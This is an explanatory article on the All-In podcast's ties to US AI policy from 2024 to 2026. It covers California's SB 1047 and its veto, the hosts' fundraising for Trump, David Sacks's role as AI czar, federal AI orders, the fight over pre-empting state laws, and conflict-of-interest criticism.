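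The description better fits licensing plans such as the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023, under which an oversight body would license developers and could audit them. Friedberg had mentioned federal proposals at the same time, so he may have confused them with SB 1047. Altman did not correct him. The April bill shared much with what Altman said he wanted, including safety testing and an agency that could issue guidance, except that the agency would belong to a single state.

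The bill came up again in December, in the episode on Google's AI turnaround, when Friedberg said incorrectly that it had specified parameter counts. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets thresholds for computation and cost. Computation is related to parameter count by a common rule of thumb, which estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the computation threshold. The largest open-weight model of the summer was therefore outside the bill. It would have been covered if Meta had trained it on 42 trillion tokens and the computing had cost more than $100 million.

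Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box and a guest on that episode, said that one user's misuse of a model could expose its developer to huge lawsuits. He was partly right, because a single user could cause the disaster that led to a case, and the bill set no ceiling on damages. But the developer was liable under the bill only if it had broken one of its duties, for instance by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards, and those duties concerned critical harms. The bill limited the civil penalty for a first violation to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. Only the state could sue over safety violations. The bill gave individual victims no new right to sue, but it left in place ordinary negligence law, which already allowed injured people to sue AI companies.

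### Supporters and critics

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about cost, because a company that was keeping its promises would already be doing much of the work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, thought its opponents were really worried about what would follow. In *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he calls it "a pretty modest bill" and says some critics saw it as the first step towards shutting down AI development, or expected other states to copy it.

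A more basic disagreement was over what the law should regulate. *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024) lists "model or end-user governance" among the debates around the bill. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to regulation "at the model level" (Midha and Harris, 2024, *California's Senate Bill 1047*). On this view, a model is a general tool, like a computer, and the law should punish the person who uses it for a crime. That works well for fraud but badly for the kind of harm the bill was about, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, because punishment comes too late and the attacker may not fear it.

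In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, the investor Sriram Krishnan called the bill harmful to startups and model development. Most startups fell well below the bill's cost threshold, but they could still have suffered if it had made Meta reluctant to publish the models they built on.

That made open weights the critics' strongest argument. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, which answered the complaint that nobody can shut down a model on a stranger's computer. The developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent modified versions from causing a critical harm, unless someone else spent more than $10 million on the modification and so became responsible for it. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs far less than that. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised Meta to keep its next model's weights private, even if the danger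 was slight.

Supporters could reply that "reasonable care" is not a guarantee, and that the bill excluded harms from information easily available elsewhere. A developer ought to hesitate before permanently releasing a model that, after a cheap modification, would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Whether the bill would have stopped harmless releases depends on how well developers can tell such a model from a safe one, and the tests for this were immature in 2024. The critics were right that uncertainty alone could deter a company, but they had less evidence that it would have deterred Meta in 2024, when its largest model was below the bill's threshold.

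The August amendments replaced the bill's criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, which left no criminal penalties in it, according to a press release reproduced in *Californians tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that this kind of regulation belonged to the federal government. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* complains that the company's four-page letter did not name a single provision that would do harm. The letter was consistent with what Altman had said on All-In about state rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks and Elon Musk supported it. The opposition from most of the leading companies counts against the idea that the bill was meant to protect them from competition.

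### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Midha and Harris wrote that it had attracted little attention until then, and All-In seems to have given it little time in the months that followed. The title of the episode after the Senate vote referred to Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI and to Nvidia. The hosts' most substantial discussions of the bill appear to be those with Altman and in December, after it had failed. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly approved the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day.

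Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises his main objection as the bill's focus on the size of a model, which would miss smaller models in risky uses and burden large ones in harmless uses. It also says he preferred federal regulation, but his veto message accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Newsom's objection conflicts with that of startups and their investors, who wanted the law to leave small developers alone. A high threshold does that, while a law based on risk could have reached companies that SB 1047 exempted. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor from Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require outside audits.

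## June to December: the Trump campaign, AI policy and what followed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, All-In hosts Sacks and Palihapitiya had been publicly backing Donald Trump for almost four months. On 6 June, a week after a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies, they hosted a fundraiser for him at Sacks's house in Pacific Heights, a wealthy part of San Francisco. Tickets cost $50,000, or $300,000 for a tier that included a photograph with Trump, according to NBC Connecticut.

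A campaign official said the event raised $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024). *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump*, from the conservative site The Western Journal, reported that Sacks gave the same figure on television and said the hosts had hoped for $5 million. About 100 people came. The total comes from Trump's side, but it fits the ticket prices, since 28 guests at the higher price and 72 at the lower would have paid exactly $12 million.

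### Who backed Trump, and why

Sacks had changed his mind about Trump. He gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney in 2012 and $33,400 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2024), and after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 he said Trump had "disqualified himself" from national office. He first supported Ron DeSantis and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for the 2024 election.

He formally endorsed Trump on the day of the dinner, in a post on X that compared the Trump and Biden presidencies to an A/B test, the method software companies use to choose between two versions of a product. He wrote that Trump had done better on the economy, foreign policy, the border and "legal fairness", but did not list AI. The next evening, on Fox News, he complained of Biden's hostility to crypto and AI. *Top Silicon Valley investor predicts 'cascade' of Trump support* (Lopez, 2024) also reported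 that, when asked what Silicon Valley's donors hoped to gain, he said their support was not transactional.

On 15 July Sacks spoke on the first day of the Republican convention (Fortune, 2024). He talked about disorder in San Francisco, inflation, illegal immigration and the war in Ukraine, which he accused Biden of provoking with talk of expanding NATO. So AI was a minor part of his public case for Trump, much smaller than the war.

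AI mattered more to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who endorsed Trump on their own podcast the next day. Their three main arguments were about taxes, AI and crypto, according to Fortune (2024). Many investors also disliked the Biden administration's opposition to mergers, because selling a startup to a bigger company is one of the main ways they get their money back. It was unclear whether Trump would be more permissive, since his running mate, JD Vance, had praised Biden's competition regulator, Lina Khan.

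Palihapitiya was listed as a co-host of the dinner, and Fortune counted him among the entrepreneurs supporting Trump's bid. Calacanis and Friedberg did not co-host it. Calacanis had often criticised Trump on the show, while Friedberg's main political complaint was about federal spending and debt, for which he blamed both parties. On 17 July Sacks posted a list of 17 prominent Trump supporters in technology and finance, with the message "Come on in, the water's warm." Calacanis and Friedberg were not on the list, but neither was Palihapitiya, so it is weak evidence about any one person. All-In as a show did not endorse a candidate.

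The Los Angeles Times noted that most technology entrepreneurs in northern California still supported Democrats. The group VCs for Kamala had raised about $176,000 for Kamala Harris by early August, according to Fortune (2024). Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, said in 2024 that Trump had "depraved values". In March 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he "mostly" agreed with Trump's approach to AI, although he opposed most of the administration's other policies.

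### The interview of 20 June

Two weeks after the dinner, All-In released an interview with Trump. "I love David's house," he told the hosts. He said that talking to the "geniuses" from Silicon Valley at the dinner had made him realise how much electricity the country would need to lead in AI.

Trump kept returning to the subject, and in July 2026 he said that the AI industry needed "more than double what we produce right now", in remarks transcribed by Senate Democrats (2026). That is far above the forecasts. The United States generates about 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and would use at most 580 in 2028. The largest increase it projected equals about a tenth of national output, which is still a great deal to build in five years. The guests were right that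 demand would grow, and Altman had told the hosts in May 2024 that energy was a bottleneck.

Calacanis asked Trump to promise that companies could bring more of the world's "best and brightest" to America. Trump promised, and said that foreign students who graduated from an American college, including a two-year college, should automatically get a green card. This was surprising from a candidate campaigning on mass deportations. His campaign press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, soon said that the green cards would go only to the most skilled graduates, after strict vetting.

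### The platform and Sacks's appointment

The Republican platform, which the convention adopted on the day of Sacks's speech, promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. It described the order as "dangerous" and called for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had already promised to repeal the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, six months before the dinner.

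On 5 December 2024 Trump announced that Sacks would "guide policy" on AI and cryptocurrency. Trump also wanted him to "steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*. Fortune (2024) described Sacks as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley and a close associate of Vance.

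Sacks had said on All-In that a "key man" clause would probably keep him from taking a full-time job. Such a clause protects investors who chose a fund because of a particular person, typically by letting them stop the fund's new investments if that person leaves. Sacks therefore stayed at Craft Ventures and became a special government employee, who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. He also kept appearing on the podcast.

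### What the federal orders require

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The main measures that followed gave instructions to federal agencies.

| Date | Subject of the order | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | "Removing barriers" to AI | Agencies must review what they did under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicts with the new policy. White House advisers, including Sacks, must write an action plan within 180 days. |
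| 23 July 2025 | "Woke AI" | Agencies may buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. |
| 23 July 2025 | Data-center permits | Agencies must speed up environmental reviews and offer federal land for large projects, such as data centers needing more than 100 megawatts. |
| 23 July 2025 | Exports | The Commerce Department must support packages of American chips, models and software for sale abroad. |
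| 11 December 2025 | State AI laws | The Justice Department must challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department must withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. |

Trump signed the three July orders at a summit in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". All-In, which had previously criticised government policy on AI, hosted it with Hill and Valley, a group of technology investors and legislators. At the summit, the administration published its 28-page AI Action Plan, which Sacks had helped to write. Fortune (2025) described Sacks and his co-hosts going through the plan on stage and interviewing guests including Vance. Jacob Helberg, a founder of Hill and Valley, was also on stage. He had been on Sacks's list of Trump supporters a year earlier and was now Trump's nominee for a State Department post. All-In then recapped the summit, the plan and Trump's speech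 in a regular episode, whose transcript appears in Speak AI's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*.

The plan largely favours faster AI development through fewer rules, more energy and more data centers. It encourages open-weight models, as the hosts had in 2024, and recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding. But it also tells government scientists to test frontier models for national-security risks, including help with making weapons, and calls for screening of synthetic DNA orders. These recommendations resemble the testing that Altman had called common ground in his interview, but they don't require developers to get a licence from an agency before releasing a model.

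#### The order on "woke AI" and the Gemini images

The July order's first example of the problem it is meant to solve is a major AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, "including the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings", when users asked for pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but these are the Gemini pictures of February 2024. The order attributes them to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Sacks had given the same explanation on All-In, while Google had admitted only to a badly tuned correction.

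The order applies only to what the government buys and doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public. A company selling a language model to a federal agency must aim for historical accuracy in the model's answers, have the model acknowledge uncertainty, and not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The company can show compliance by disclosing the model's standing instructions or test results, without handing over its weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms, the company may have to pay the cost of shutting the system down.

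The accuracy rule applies easily to the Viking pictures, but neutrality is harder to judge. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "dogma", so a supplier could reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for progressive bias than for conservative bias.

### The dispute over state laws

Altman told the hosts in May 2024 that he feared each state making its own AI rules. By late 2025 the administration was pressing for federal law to override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. An earlier attempt had failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

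In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Technology companies, with Sacks's backing, tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill. That attempt appeared to have failed by 2 December, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*). Trump signed his order nine days later.

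Congress can override a state law by statute and a court can strike one down, but a president cannot cancel one by executive order. The December order therefore created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and used broadband grants to pressure states. It also directed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a federal law. The resulting framework, published in March 2026, would shield developers from some lawsuits and create no new federal agency to write rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Sacks had opposed a licensing agency since Altman proposed one in 2023.

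The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business practices, for a statement on state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The legal theory is that such laws conflict with the federal ban on deceiving customers. If a state makes a developer adjust accurate outputs so that they do not disadvantage a racial group, the adjusted outputs are deceptive on this theory. The developer cannot obey both laws, and the federal one prevails. This is close to the complaint about Gemini, that correcting for bias had made its answers false. The theory works only if the state law requires false answers, and many do not. For example, a rule that companies must tell job applicants when software has assessed them does not change any answers.

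In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft that applied this theory to laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Colorado had replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before a court ruled. The suits may have had some effect, although industry had been lobbying against the law since 2024. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that other states were regulating AI more than before.

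Congress had still not passed a pre-emption law by the end of November 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 260-page draft that would have overridden some state rules for three years. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had a rival version with strict protections for children. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 1047 had included duties in all three areas.

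On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws but let states keep those that protect the public more than the federal law does. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an accident, for example, a state could still require a report within 24. Companies would then have to follow the strictest state's rules, the situation Trump's order was supposed to end. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so the floor has a better chance than it did in June.

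### Sacks's role after March 2026

Sacks left the post of AI and crypto czar on 26 March 2026, saying that he had used up his time as a special government employee, according to Reuters. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can make recommendations but does not run any agency. But Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* cited an unnamed White House adviser who said that Sacks would keep his duties as czar. *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump said in September he would appoint an AI czar, which suggests that Sacks no longer had the job.

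Sacks kept speaking about AI policy, and his views had changed little since 2023. Fortune reported that in August 2026 he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. In it, he said of fears about the technology, "I think this is becoming a panic."

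### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers for both crypto and AI. The New York Times investigation found 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Craft's holdings have included the defence company Anduril and the AI coding startup Replit, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

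The partners in a venture firm commonly keep about a fifth of a fund's profits. If a change in policy added $100 million to the fund's profits, they would share about $20 million. A partner can benefit in this way without intervening on behalf of a particular company, because lighter rules or cheaper electricity can raise the value of many AI companies at once.

The critics also objected to the access All-In could offer. According to the Times, the show had asked sponsors of the July summit for $1 million each, in return for benefits including a private reception. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, intervened so that All-In would not be the only host. George Packer of The Atlantic made a broader charge in an article he discussed with Spokane Public Radio (2026). Its subtitle accuses Sacks and the "new tech right" of having "captured Washington", much the same accusation Sacks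 had made against Altman.

Sacks called the Times article a hoax. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that government ethics officials had decided which kinds of AI investment he had to sell, and that the job had cost him money. The White House's crypto waiver supports part of this, recording that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, at least $85 million of it his own.

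His reply is a fairly good defense against the charge that he broke the law, but a weaker one against the charge of bias, because a waiver permits a conflict of interest without removing it. Still, Sacks had argued against AI licensing on the podcast in 2023, before he had any prospect of office, and nobody has shown that he changed a policy to help a particular investment. The stronger complaint is that the waivers left the public to trust that a man with hundreds of technology investments would not let them influence his decisions.

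### How much the podcast influenced policy

The strongest evidence of influence is Trump's own statement about electricity, but he credited the guests at a dinner, not the podcast. The show did help make Sacks a national figure, and Fortune wrote that he had "earned a national following" through it. It also let Trump speak at length to an audience of founders and investors. Nobody knows how many votes or donations that brought him, because nobody has separated the effect of All-In from that of everything else its listeners saw and heard.

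Most of the policies had other sources as well. Trump had already promised to repeal Biden's order when the dinner took place. Newspapers, Musk and thousands of people on X had publicised the Gemini pictures, so the order on "woke AI" would probably have contained the same examples even if All-In had never discussed them. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal rules to replace state ones. Musk spent more than $250 million on the election, over 20 times what the dinner raised. Inside the White House, Sacks shared the work on AI policy with the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and Sriram Krishnan, the investor who had attacked SB 1047. For a time Wiles coordinated the departments that dealt with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

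The green-card promise is a clearer test, because Trump made it on the show in response to a host's request. He did not keep it in his first year back in office. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, including many graduates of American universities.
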